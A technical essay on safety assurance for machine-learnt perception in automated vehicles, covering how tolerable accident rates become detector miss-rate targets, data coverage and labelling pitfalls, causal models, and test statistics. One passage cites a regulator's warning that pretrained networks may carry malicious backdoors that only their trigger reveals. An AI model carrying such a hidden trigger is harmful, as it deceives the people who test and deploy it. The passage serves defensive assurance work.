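Engineers have to write safety requirements for a pedestrian detector in terms of its output, and they can easily lose details when they do. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify a pedestrian" into a requirement that every box the detector produces be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that never drew a box would meet this requirement, so a second requirement has to limit misses.

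*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system, gives a fuller set of requirements. These apply when the radar has found an object less than four seconds from collision. The detector's false negative rate must not exceed 7% within 50 metres, and the detector must place people within 50 cm of their true position. In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, it must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. This limit on repeated misses is much better than an average alone, but it doesn't cover the remaining 1% of sequences, which could all show the same kind of person.

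*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* gives such requirements a common form. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A stands for the assumptions about the domain, M(i) for the system's output and G for the guarantee that the output has to satisfy. "A person stands within 50 metres, at least half visible" could be an assumption, and "a box covers the person" a guarantee. Since no one can prove this for all inputs, the practical version requires that the guarantee hold with at least a stated probability, weighting each input by how often it occurs in the domain. For driving, nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

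### From a tolerable accident rate to a target for the model

The requirements still need numbers. Oboril and colleagues start from the observation that a perception error causes a collision only in a dangerous situation:

λ = λₚ × p,

where λ is the number of collisions per hour, λₚ the number of perception errors per hour and p the probability of being in a situation where an error leads to a collision. They worked this out for vehicles that follow others on German motorways, using 150 hours of drone recordings. At typical speeds, a vehicle was in a relevant situation about 19.9% of the time. Human drivers there have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To reach one in a million hours, an automated vehicle could have at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, severe misses per hour.

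Oboril and colleagues then ran the calculation forwards for an academic lidar-based detector. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it produced 17 frames with severe misses, about 12 an hour, which works out at a collision every 25 minutes. This figure is not a forecast, because a production vehicle would have several sensors and the calculation assumed the worst about the vehicle ahead. The calculation also treats each frame as a new situation, so one miss that lasts 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each, although the consequences are very different. They left this problem for later work.

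Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes the derivation down to the single image. The example is an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The steps are:

1. The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor, which aviation guidance tolerates at 10⁻³ per flight hour. After a fault tree has shared this out, the sign detector may fail in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.
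2. The software examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it has detected one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more.
3. If each image has the same miss probability q, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.
4. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
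5. The number of test images comes from Hoeffding's inequality, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Here ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 (half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1) and δ = 0.001, n is at least 26,393 independent images.

So a detector that misses one image in ten could satisfy an objective of one failure in 5,000. This result depends heavily on the assumption in step 3 that successive images are independent. Pai acknowledges that images from a moving aircraft are not, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as engineers verify those requirements on real sequences.

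That defence is only partly convincing. A detector could miss every image of one sign in ten and no image of the others. It would meet the per-image requirement exactly but fail in one taxi operation in ten, which is 500 times the rate the objective allows. The requirement per taxi operation therefore still has to apply and have its own tests, and Pai lists it among the requirements to verify. Pai also acknowledges that the targets are too optimistic because the derivation leaves out false alarms and wrong classifications.

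### A target for the pedestrian detector

The detector's limit of one missed person in 2,000 keeps the following product at the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷:

failures to brake per hour = r × m × s,

where r is the number of encounters per hour in which the vehicle has to brake for a person (1/1,000 in the invented example), m is the share of those encounters that the detector misses, and s is the probability that the radar brake then fails too (1/5).

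To get from encounters to frames, suppose a person comes into view 37 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 23 metres to stop. That leaves 14 metres, or one second, in which the camera takes ten frames. Suppose also that the tracker reports a person once it has five detections, so six misses in ten frames are too many. If misses were independent, the binomial formula would give an allowable miss rate of about 12% of frames.

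The table applies the same rule to three imaginary detectors.

| How the detector misses people | Frames missed on average | Encounters missed | Meets the limit of 1 in 2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, equally for everyone | 12% | 1 in 2,500 | Yes |
| Every frame of 1 person in 100, and 9% of frames at random for the rest | 10% | 1 in 99 | No, 20 times too many |
| Every frame of 1 person in 100, and no frames of the rest | 1% | 1 in 100 | No, 20 times too many |

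The detector that is right in 99% of frames would fail to brake once in 500,000 hours instead of once in 10 million, while the one that is right in 88% would be acceptable. Average accuracy therefore can't serve as a safety requirement, however high it is. Real detectors are probably closer to the lower rows than to the top one, because frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes and lighting. An average over a whole data set is also weak evidence because many of the frames show people who are nowhere near the vehicle's path.

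A better requirement limits missed encounters and applies the limit separately to groups such as people who are crouching, people in dark clothes at night, and people who emerge from behind parked cars. A detector that never detects people in one group then fails the robustness requirement, even if its average performance is good. Testing this is expensive because each group needs its own test encounters.

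The accuracy of the result also depends on r and s. If the vehicle had to brake for a person once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the limit would fall to one in 20,000. The factors are also not independent. People may step into the road more often late at night near bars, where the light is poor, so a single average for m could be too low where encounters are most frequent. Good data for r are also hard to get. Oboril and colleagues found that even 150 hours of recordings were not enough to determine the distribution of speeds on German motorways, and they point out that automated vehicles may get into dangerous situations more or less often than the human drivers in the recordings.

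### What to file

Principle 1 leaves a fairly short paper trail, and a reviewer can find many omissions by comparing one document with another.

| Evidence | What it should contain | How an omission shows |
|---|---|---|
| Domain description and validation report | Roads, weather, light and people, with reasons for believing the list is right | Rain is in the domain, but no scenario or requirement mentions it |
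| Hazard log | Accidents, hazards, causes, risks and possible mitigations | A hazard has no requirement, or a requirement has no hazard |
| Derivation record | Each step from the tolerable accident rate to the model's target, with the source of every number | A round figure such as "95% accuracy" has no calculation behind it |
| Independent review | Objections from people outside the project, and what the team did about them | The report contains signatures but no objections |

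The derivation record needs to include modelling choices as well as data. Pai reports that an earlier assessment of the same aircraft system used a Poisson distribution, required five detections instead of six, and derived a tolerable miss rate of 0.19 per image. Without a record of these choices, a reviewer would see two targets for one system, one nearly twice the other, and would not know why they differ.

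Comparing the documents with each other only reveals inconsistencies. If nobody thought of a person lying in the road, that hazard will be missing from the domain description, the hazard log and the requirements, and the file will look complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that a hazard analysis is complete and valid if suitably qualified people have followed appropriate methods, and adds that the challenge for ML is to show how a team might meet such claims. This argument is about the process, and a competent team can still overlook a hazard. The independent review is the evidence most likely to reveal the omission.

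### Scenarios and the problem of coverage

McDermid and colleagues think hazards can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario, because the environment is so complex. They raise the concern that the scenarios may not be sufficient, and present methods don't resolve it. The scenario "a pedestrian crosses at night in the rain" doesn't specify how hard it is raining, where the nearest lamp is or what the pedestrian is wearing, so a detector can pass one version and fail another. Adding detail makes each scenario more specific but multiplies the number of scenarios. Ten attributes with four values each already give more than a million combinations, and no one can show that ten attributes are enough. The AMLAS guidance uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the requirements they write.

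Some researchers propose describing the environment with a causal model instead of a list. The model records which conditions influence which others, so an engineer can calculate what happens when one changes. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a version that also includes the system's internal state and its safe operating limits. The aim is to trace hazards through the model and derive requirements from it.

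These are different from the "world models" that AI developers train to predict what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a predictive model that learns that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. A safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse, which a correlation doesn't establish.

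Gansch and colleagues show with a small calculation how a correlation can mislead. In their example, sunshine makes objects bright, and the detector also works better in sunshine for other reasons. It misses 5.5% of all objects but only 4.8% of bright ones, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image. In any given weather, though, the detector does best at medium brightness. In the notation of causal inference,

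P(miss | bright) = 4.8%, but P(miss | do(bright)) = 5.9%,

where "do" means that someone makes the objects bright and leaves the weather as it is. The brightening software they modelled raised the miss rate to 5.66%, while software that shifted images towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%. A robustness requirement based on the correlation would have aimed at the wrong variable.

They also modelled a vehicle with two different sensors. A fault tree treats its basic causes as independent, but in their causal network dense traffic can both hide objects from one sensor and degrade the other. In this network, the combined system is nearly ten times as likely to miss an object in dense traffic as in light traffic. It is 32 times as likely to miss one when dense traffic and heavy occlusion are both present as when neither is. The camera and radar that both lose a child between parked cars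 have this kind of common cause, and a causal model lets engineers record it before they claim independence.

The demonstrations so far are mostly worked examples. Gansch and colleagues used invented data and name validation on a real system as the next step. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) models a road surface with reduced friction in detail. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications* (2025), which they call a vision paper, Heyn, Mao and colleagues use a causal model of an industrial fault detection system to derive requirements for the model and its data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends causal relations because they let engineers combine separate data sources when no single data set covers all the variables.

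Causal models seem more promising for making requirements specific than for covering all the hazards. Engineers can use them to find which of the million combinations of conditions matter most, write precise requirements for those, and spend less effort on the rest. But Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the model's structure and to use data only for the probabilities, and experts can miss a cause just as they can miss a scenario. A trial would be more informative than further worked examples. One team would list scenarios, another would build a causal model, and both would compare their results with hazards later found on the road.

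## Evidence that the data and training preserve the intent of the requirements

In hand-written software, engineers refine a requirement layer by layer until a programmer can code it, and reviewers can compare each layer with the one above. In the pedestrian detector, engineers instead implement the requirement to find a crouching person through the choice of images, the boxes that people draw on them, the loss function, the type of network and the conversion of the trained network to run on the vehicle's computer. Any of these steps can fail to preserve the intent, so Principle 2 calls for a check and a record at each one.

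The team starts from the list of cases that Ashmore recommends. His example in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019), for an aircraft's "on the ground" signal, includes a broken weight switch as well as bad weather. The detector's list should include a scratched lens as well as rain and darkness. Ashmore warns that data on some failure conditions may be difficult or even unethical to obtain.

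### Four properties of the data

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, four properties that come from the survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson explain that completeness compares the data with the domain in which the system will operate, while balance compares parts of the data set with each other. A set with 1,000 adults and 1,000 children is balanced, but it is incomplete if they are all standing on zebra crossings and the system will also encounter people elsewhere. A network trained on that set may learn to look for the stripes.

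| Property | Test for the pedestrian detector | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Compare the camera's position, lens and resolution with the vehicle's, and the streets with the operational design domain | Source and camera details for every recording |
| Completeness | Count the people in each combination of lighting, distance and occlusion | Coverage table with its empty cells |
| Accuracy | Have a second person label a random sample of images without seeing the first labels | Disagreements and how the team resolved them |
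| Balance | Compare the number of examples and the errors for each group of people | Counts before and after any resampling, with reasons |

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues carried out such a check for a car approaching crossings on UK roads in daylight. They derived 14 data requirements and compared them with JAAD, a public set of driving videos. The image format and camera position were acceptable, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and showed no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. They also showed no fog, running pedestrians, people with disabilities or people carrying umbrellas. Most of the people in the videos were close to the car, although the car had to detect people from 50 metres away.

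The detector that Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD was also weakest at long range. Its log-average miss rate, which averages misses over several false-alarm settings, was 8% for unobstructed people 100 to 200 pixels tall but 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. This makes the shortage of distant people more worrying, though it doesn't prove that the shortage caused the misses, because small figures are hard to detect whatever the training data.

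A team can also appear to meet a data requirement when it hasn't. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates a car-industry specification for AI safety with a road-sign detector. One requirement calls for images of every viable combination of six features, such as rain, fog and glare. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes of sign would take 74,304 images, but the data set has about 52,000. Some combinations may not be viable, but the example checks the features one at a time, so the check can't show which combinations are missing.

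The same example balances the data by merging several rare wildlife signs into one class, but the detector can no longer identify which animal a sign shows. That may not matter for safety, but someone has to decide this at vehicle level, because merging the classes changes what the detector does as well as balancing the data.

### A coverage table for the detector

The pedestrian detector has to find people by day and under street lamps, at distances from 37 metres, where they come into view, down to 23 metres, the stopping distance at 50 km/h. The table shows invented counts for the detector's training images. Each count is the number of distinct people, not frames, and the same person can appear in more than one cell as the vehicle approaches.

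| Lighting and distance | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, under 23 m | 4,100 | 1,200 | 310 |
| Day, 23–37 m | 2,600 | 540 | 90 |
| Street lamps, under 23 m | 900 | 210 | 40 |
| Street lamps, 23–37 m | 380 | 25 | 0 |

The empty cell represents someone stepping out from between parked cars at night. The network may still detect such people, because it was trained on hidden people by day and visible people at night, but nothing in the training data specifies that it should. The team therefore records an assurance deficit, listing the claim in doubt (that the detector finds people under street lamps early enough for the car to stop), the missing combination, the hazard, and the person who has to decide what to do.

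One option is to stage the scene with actors and a stationary vehicle. Another is to limit the vehicle to 30 km/h at night on streets with parked cars. At that speed it stops in about 10 metres, so it can detect people at closer range and still stop in time. The table has only 40 examples of mostly hidden people at that range, but it has none at the range needed for higher speeds. Relying on the radar brake is a poor solution because the radar may also lose a child between parked cars.

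The table alone does not show whether 25 or 40 people are enough. Even a count of 380 can mislead. JAAD covers only five locations, and most of its videos come from one of them, so all 380 people could have walked under the same few lamps. The team should record the number of locations and recording days for each cell.

### How labelling instructions change the requirement

Suppose the requirement covers everyone in the vehicle's path, but the labelling guide tells staff to draw a box around "every person walking or standing". A careful labeller will leave out a woman in a wheelchair. During training, the loss then increases whenever the network draws a box around her, which trains it to ignore wheelchair users. If the test images are labelled using the same guide, the test won't count the failure to detect her as a miss.

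If the guide excludes very small figures, such as anyone under 50 pixels tall, it similarly sets a maximum range for the detector, and the person who wrote it may never have seen the calculation of 37 metres. Safety engineers therefore have to review the guide against the requirement and approve each new version, as they would a design document. They should settle doubtful cases with example pictures, including people on scooters, people lying down, a child in a pushchair and a reflection in a shop window.

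Labellers also make ordinary mistakes. *Safety Systems* (2020), the newsletter of the Safety Critical Systems Club, reported that a popular data set for self-driving cars lacked labels for cyclists and pedestrians in hundreds of images. Paterson and colleagues suggest training the labellers and checking a random sample of their boxes. But checking existing boxes can't reveal a person who has no box, so reviewers have to search whole images. They also need to work from the safety requirement, not just the guide, or they will repeat the guide's omissions.

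Random samples are also too small to find problems with rare groups. If one person in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 300 people has about a three in four chance of including no wheelchair users. The team should deliberately search for images of rare groups and check all of them. Gauerhof and colleagues could find out which software JAAD's labellers had used, but not how anyone had made sure the boxes were right.

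Even the permitted size of a box depends on the vehicle. Gauerhof and colleagues set the same 10% limit for labels as the AMLAS guidance sets for the detector's boxes, but their detector must place people within 50 cm of their true position. If a vehicle estimated distance from box height, a box 10% too tall would make someone 50 metres away appear about 4.5 metres too close. The 10% limit may be harmless for their car because its stereo camera can measure distance without relying on box height. A team that used the same limit for a vehicle with a single camera would have to justify it again.

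### Synthetic images and pretrained networks

Developers often fill gaps in the coverage table with synthetic images. In the road-sign example, Hawkins describes using simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, with random checks of the AI-generated images. These checks are needed because a generator that adds heavy rain may also blur out a person who is still labelled in the image. The checks can't show that the network will respond to artificial rain as it does to real rain.

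The obvious test is to compare the detector's results on synthetic and real images of the same condition, but developers need synthetic images most where they have no real ones. A partial solution is to try the generator on a cell with plenty of real data. The team could set aside the real images of the 540 half-hidden people seen by day at 23 to 37 metres, replace them with synthetic ones, retrain the network and test it on the real images. Good results would support using the same generator for the empty night-time cell, though night scenes might still expose faults that daylight doesn't.

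According to a study of AI components published by ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, building confidence in a model trained only on simulated data is likely to be difficult, because even detailed simulations simplify reality and little is known about how small differences affect the model. The study accepts simulated data as a supplement to other sources. The record should identify each synthetic image and list the generator and its version, the real image it came from and the cell it was meant to fill.

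Pretrained networks also raise the problem of missing training records. The ONR study warns that these gaps allow accidental or malicious backdoors, which make a network misbehave in specific circumstances. The study considers the risk potentially acceptable, particularly in lower-hazard applications where building an equivalent model from scratch would be disproportionate. The risk is less clearly acceptable in an automated vehicle that brakes for pedestrians.

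Paterson and colleagues justify reusing a truck's network by saying that the driving scenes are similar. That similarity may speed up training, but it is weak evidence for safety. A truck's camera usually sits higher, so a person close to the vehicle looks different. Developers can train a second detector from another starting point and compare the two detectors for each group of people. A large difference would show that the old network influenced the results, but the comparison is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the test images contain its trigger.

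### The loss function and the choice of model

The loss function determines which errors training reduces most. An ordinary loss treats a missed person ten metres ahead much like a missed person on the far pavement. If 1% of the people in the images are crouching, a network can miss all of them and offset the loss by fitting tighter boxes around everyone else. Developers can give some errors more weight, but the weights are then safety decisions that they have to explain in the record. To check the training, developers calculate the loss separately for each group in the coverage table and compare it with the severity of the hazard. Paterson and colleagues mention work by Jia's group that used safety analysis to shape the loss for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward.

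The choice of network can also affect safety. Some networks accept only small images, and shrinking a frame to a third of its width and height turns a 60-pixel person into a 20-pixel one. A developer might choose such a network for its speed without realising that it shortens the detector's range. The development log should therefore explain why the team chose or rejected each option and how that option affects the safety requirements.

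Training also involves chance, so repeating it on the same data gives a different model. In the process Paterson and colleagues describe, developers train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and plot missed objects against false detections. They choose from the models that no other candidate beats on both measures. For the pedestrian detector, one candidate might miss fewer people but brake more often when no one is there. Safety engineers have to be involved in that choice, because it trades the risk of hitting a pedestrian against the risk of being hit from behind. The log has to identify the exact model file, since evidence about one candidate doesn't automatically apply to another.

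### Conversion to the vehicle's hardware

A network trained on large computers usually has to shrink before it can run in a vehicle. Quantisation shrinks it by storing the parameters with fewer digits, which can make weak detections disappear. Paterson and colleagues recommend repeating the verification on the target hardware. The team should also run the same images through both versions and look at every person that only the original detected, to check whether most of them are distant or in dark clothes.

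Speed can matter as much as precision. At ten frames a second, a detector that misses 12% of frames at random just meets the limit of one missed person in 2,000. If the vehicle's computer manages only eight frames a second, the tracker still needs its five detections, so the detector can miss at most three frames instead of five, and

P(miss the person) = Σ C(8, i) × 0.12ⁱ × 0.88⁸⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 4 to 8, ≈ 0.0097.

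That is about 1 person in 100, almost 20 times the limit, even though the network's output for each frame hasn't changed. The evidence is a test report from the vehicle's own computer that gives the frame rates under full load and the versions of the hardware, conversion software and model.

### Looking for errors across the life cycle

A team that checks each step separately may overlook an error that arises between steps. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) models development as a set of artefacts, the information that flows between them and the transformations that turn one into another. It uses this model to systematically identify where developers could introduce hazardous errors, and proposes product, process and goal-based controls to reduce and manage them.

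The table applies this idea to the pedestrian detector. Here a product control checks a finished item, a process control governs how people make it, and a goal-based control sets a result that the team can demonstrate in any suitable way.

| Transformation and possible error | Product control | Process control | Goal-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets to images: no hidden people at night | Coverage table | Recording plan based on the hazard log | The images represent every hazardous condition in the domain |
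| Images to labels: wheelchair users left out | Second labelling of whole images | Safety review of the labelling guide | The labels match the requirement's meaning of "person" |
| Labels to model: crouching people sacrificed for a better average | Loss for each group | Logged reasons for weights and model choice | Training favours no group at the expense of a safety limit |
| Model to vehicle: slow or less precise detection | Comparison of both versions on the same images | Controlled versions of conversion software | The converted model still meets every requirement |

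Teams can apply the product and process controls now. The controls take staff time and storage, and most use methods that ML developers already know. The team has to start the logs at the beginning, because people can rarely reconstruct months later why they discarded a recording or changed a weight. The goals are harder to demonstrate, especially the first, which depends on knowing every hazardous condition.

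The errors also interact. McCloskey and colleagues recommend justifying every design step and suggest recording the dependencies between decisions as a network. If a developer reduces the image size, for example, the record should show that the minimum size in the labelling guide and the range in the safety requirement need to be rechecked.

### The semantic gap

These controls depend on someone having stated the intent explicitly. McDermid and colleagues point out that the goals of autonomous systems are often only partly or implicitly defined. A person asked to drive from York to London will fill in unstated details, such as that someone on hands and knees is still a pedestrian. A developer has to notice such details before the data can represent them.

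Even a precise requirement may not translate into the scores that ML developers use. In the road-sign example, the detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues, and Hawkins after them, turn this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For one class of object, average precision is the area under a curve of precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of objects found):

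AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs without any false detections and never finds the rest. Then p(r) is 1 up to r = 0.9 and 0 after that, so the score is 0.90. The detector meets the ML requirement, but if the missed signs are all within 80 metres, it fails the safety requirement that the ML requirement was supposed to express.

To justify the threshold, a safety argument needs to show that every unsafe position error also violates the ML requirement. Both accounts instead propose to show the converse, that a box which violates the ML requirement also violates the requirement on the sign's position. This shows only that the ML requirement is no stricter than necessary. The numbers are only illustrative, but two publications on assurance contain the same mistake, which suggests that a real team could easily make it.

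Paterson and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to simulate a system that obeys the ML requirements and observe what happens. The engineers could give the simulated vehicle an artificial detector that scores 0.90 by missing every frame of one sign in ten. The vehicle would drive past those signs, which would show that the requirement was wrong before anyone trained a network. This check depends on engineers choosing the most harmful errors the requirement permits, because random errors would make the requirement look safer than it is.

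Other attempts focus on the links between requirements. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace data requirements to safety requirements and to analyse how weaknesses in the data could violate those safety requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues think formal contracts between components could let software check each refinement. A contract could expose the mismatch between 90% and 95%, but it can't add wheelchair users to requirements that omit them.

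The ONR study considers it "challenging, if not impossible" to demonstrate that requirements on the data and the learning algorithm are sufficient to meet the higher-level ones, because nobody understands well enough how the data and the algorithm interact to produce the model's behaviour. A team can show that it looked for each known way of losing the intent and corrected what it found. It still needs to test whether the trained detector finds the woman in the wheelchair.

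## Evidence that the requirements are met: testing, statistics and formal verification

The team can test whether the detector recognises the woman in the wheelchair by playing it recordings of wheelchair users, rolling a wheelchair with a dummy in front of a test vehicle, or simulating the scene. Principle 3 requires evidence that every safety requirement is met. The detector's main requirement is to miss no more than one person in 2,000 encounters, both overall and within each group of people.

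Engineers can find faults by testing the detector in situations where they expect it to fail. To estimate how often it will fail in service, they need a sample that follows the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a team can complete every scenario on its list and still not know the remaining risk. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation, so a team could fix many such faults and barely improve safety.

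| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Miss rate on recordings the developers never saw | Conditions missing from the recordings | New recordings and labels |
| Test by slice | Which groups and conditions the detector handles badly | Slices that nobody defined | Enough different people in each slice |
| Robustness test | Effect of known disturbances, such as rain | Disturbances that nobody thought of | Staging or generating the variations |
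| Simulation | Reaction of the whole vehicle in dangerous scenes | Whether real cameras and people behave the same way | Building the simulator and checking it against reality |
| Formal verification | That no input in a defined set causes a failure | Every input outside the set | Computing time, which grows steeply with network size |
| Field trial | Performance of the complete vehicle in real traffic | Rare failures | Vehicles, staff and years of driving |

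### Testing the detector

For held-out tests, the National Academies recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. This independence helps with labels as well as images, because the testers don't repeat the omissions in the developers' labelling guide.

A slice is a part of the operational design domain, such as children at long range or adults at night. The tests in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* showed that the braking system had trouble with children mostly at long distances, where a child covers only a few pixels. Whether this matters depends on how far away the vehicle has to start braking.

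Robustness tests change the input and check whether the answer stays correct. The National Academies describe a network that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background, and suggest altering backgrounds to expose such shortcuts. For the pedestrian detector, the team could erase the stripes from pictures of people on zebra crossings. Deliberate attacks, such as stickers that confuse a camera, are harder to withstand. In their 2025 report, the National Academies say the best accuracy under attack was little more than 70% on RobustBench, an established benchmark.

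Testing one disturbance at a time can miss effects that appear only when disturbances combine. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, shows this with simulated data. Engineers test which of four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane. They change one factor at a time over 100 runs and conclude that the other vehicle's angle probably has no effect. They then test all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each, and find that the angle does have an effect. In the formula used to generate the data, the angle has a large effect at high speed but none at low speed, and the one-at-a-time runs varied it only at low speed. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could work in rain by day and on dry nights but fail in rain at night.

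### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the detector misses each person with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all n people in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, engineers look for the value at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

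p ≈ 3/n.

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This means that a detector with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. It doesn't mean that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

To support the limit of one miss in 2,000, the pedestrian detector has to find everyone in about 6,000 encounters. A single miss fails the test, so even a detector with half the allowed miss rate has only a 22% chance of passing. The team could plan from the start to allow one miss, but would then need about 9,500 encounters.

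In the invented example, a vehicle has to brake for a person once every 1,000 hours, so 6,000 encounters would take six million hours of ordinary driving. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would need almost seven years. Testing the whole vehicle against its limit of one failure to brake in 10 million hours would take the same fleet 34 years. The team therefore has to stage most of the encounters.

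The same bound applies to distance. The University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), a blog post by Simon Burton of Bosch, uses an average of 3.85 million km between collisions, taken from German crash statistics. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does as well, its developers need about 11.6 million km (3 × 3.85 million) of driving without a collision. For motorway driving, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) cites a requirement of 6.62 billion km, which would produce about 1.53 billion terabytes of data, or roughly 230 gigabytes per kilometre.

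The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the general formula from ISO 21448:

distance = −ln(α) / accepted failure rate,

where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is exactly at the limit. According to them, the standard's example uses 67% confidence, so α is 0.33 and such a system passes one time in three. Raising the confidence to 99% makes the distance 4.2 times as long. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would be correct for a starting point of 63%.) The standard doesn't set a minimum confidence level, so a reviewer should look for this number before being impressed by the distance.

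Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a larger test that allows failures. They want 99.99% confidence that a component misses at most 0.2% of stop signs. On 100,000 images, a component exactly at that limit would miss about 200 signs, but it must miss fewer than 149 to pass. They then allow for the vehicle being outside its approved domain 0.05% of the time. Nobody can test the component properly there, so they assume it misses every sign, which lowers the limit inside the domain to about 0.15%. The pedestrian detector's limit is only 0.05%, so the same share of encounters outside the domain would use up all of it.

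### When the bound is wrong

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and drawn from the operational profile, and nobody has tuned the detector to the test. Test reports often display n prominently but give little detail about these conditions.

Suppose the team stages its 6,000 encounters at 60 places, 100 at each, and the lighting at one place in 100 makes the detector miss everyone. Its true miss rate is then at least 1%, 20 times the limit. But the probability that none of the 60 places has this lighting is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, so the detector can easily pass without a single miss. For faults that depend on the place, the test has 60 independent trials instead of 6,000, and the bound is 3/60, or 5%. Counting frames instead of encounters overstates the number of independent trials even more.

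An unrepresentative sample can be just as misleading. For example, a detector might miss one person in 20,000 by day and one in 200 at night, with 30% of real encounters at night. Overall it would miss about one person in 650, three times the limit. In a representative test of 6,000 encounters, it would have about a one in 10,000 chance of passing. If only 3% of the test encounters were at night, because testers preferred to work by day, its chance of passing would rise to 30%.

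Reusing a test can also weaken the evidence it provides. If a team retrains the detector on its misses and runs the same test again, a perfect score shows little more than that the detector has learned those cases. Testing several candidates and choosing one that passes also weakens the evidence. Each of 20 detectors exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. A team also may not simply extend a test that has gone badly, because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, this gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. BMW's framework recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data. Teams should also record how many models they have already run on the test and how much the developers learned from each result.

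### Weighting robustness by operational profile

A robustness test shows how the detector handles variations of one image, but not how often the vehicle will encounter that kind of image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the two. They divide the possible inputs into cells, so small that every input in a cell should get the same answer. For each cell, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter an input from it and how often the model gets variations within it wrong. The failure probability for a random input is then

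P(failure) = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and fᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

The table uses four very large cells and invented figures for the pedestrian detector.

| Situation | Share of encounters (w) | Miss probability (f) | w × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, visible | 70% | 0.0001 | 0.000070 |
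| Day, partly hidden | 15% | 0.0005 | 0.000075 |
| Night, visible | 12% | 0.001 | 0.000120 |
| Night, partly hidden | 3% | 0.02 | 0.000600 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.000865 |

The total is about one miss in 1,200, which is over the limit of one in 2,000. Partly hidden people at night make up 3% of the encounters but almost 70% of the misses, so the developers know where to improve the detector. However, the result is sensitive to errors in the traffic data behind the profile. If partly hidden people at night really made up 1% of encounters, and visible people by day made up the difference, the total would fall to one in 2,100 and the same detector would pass.

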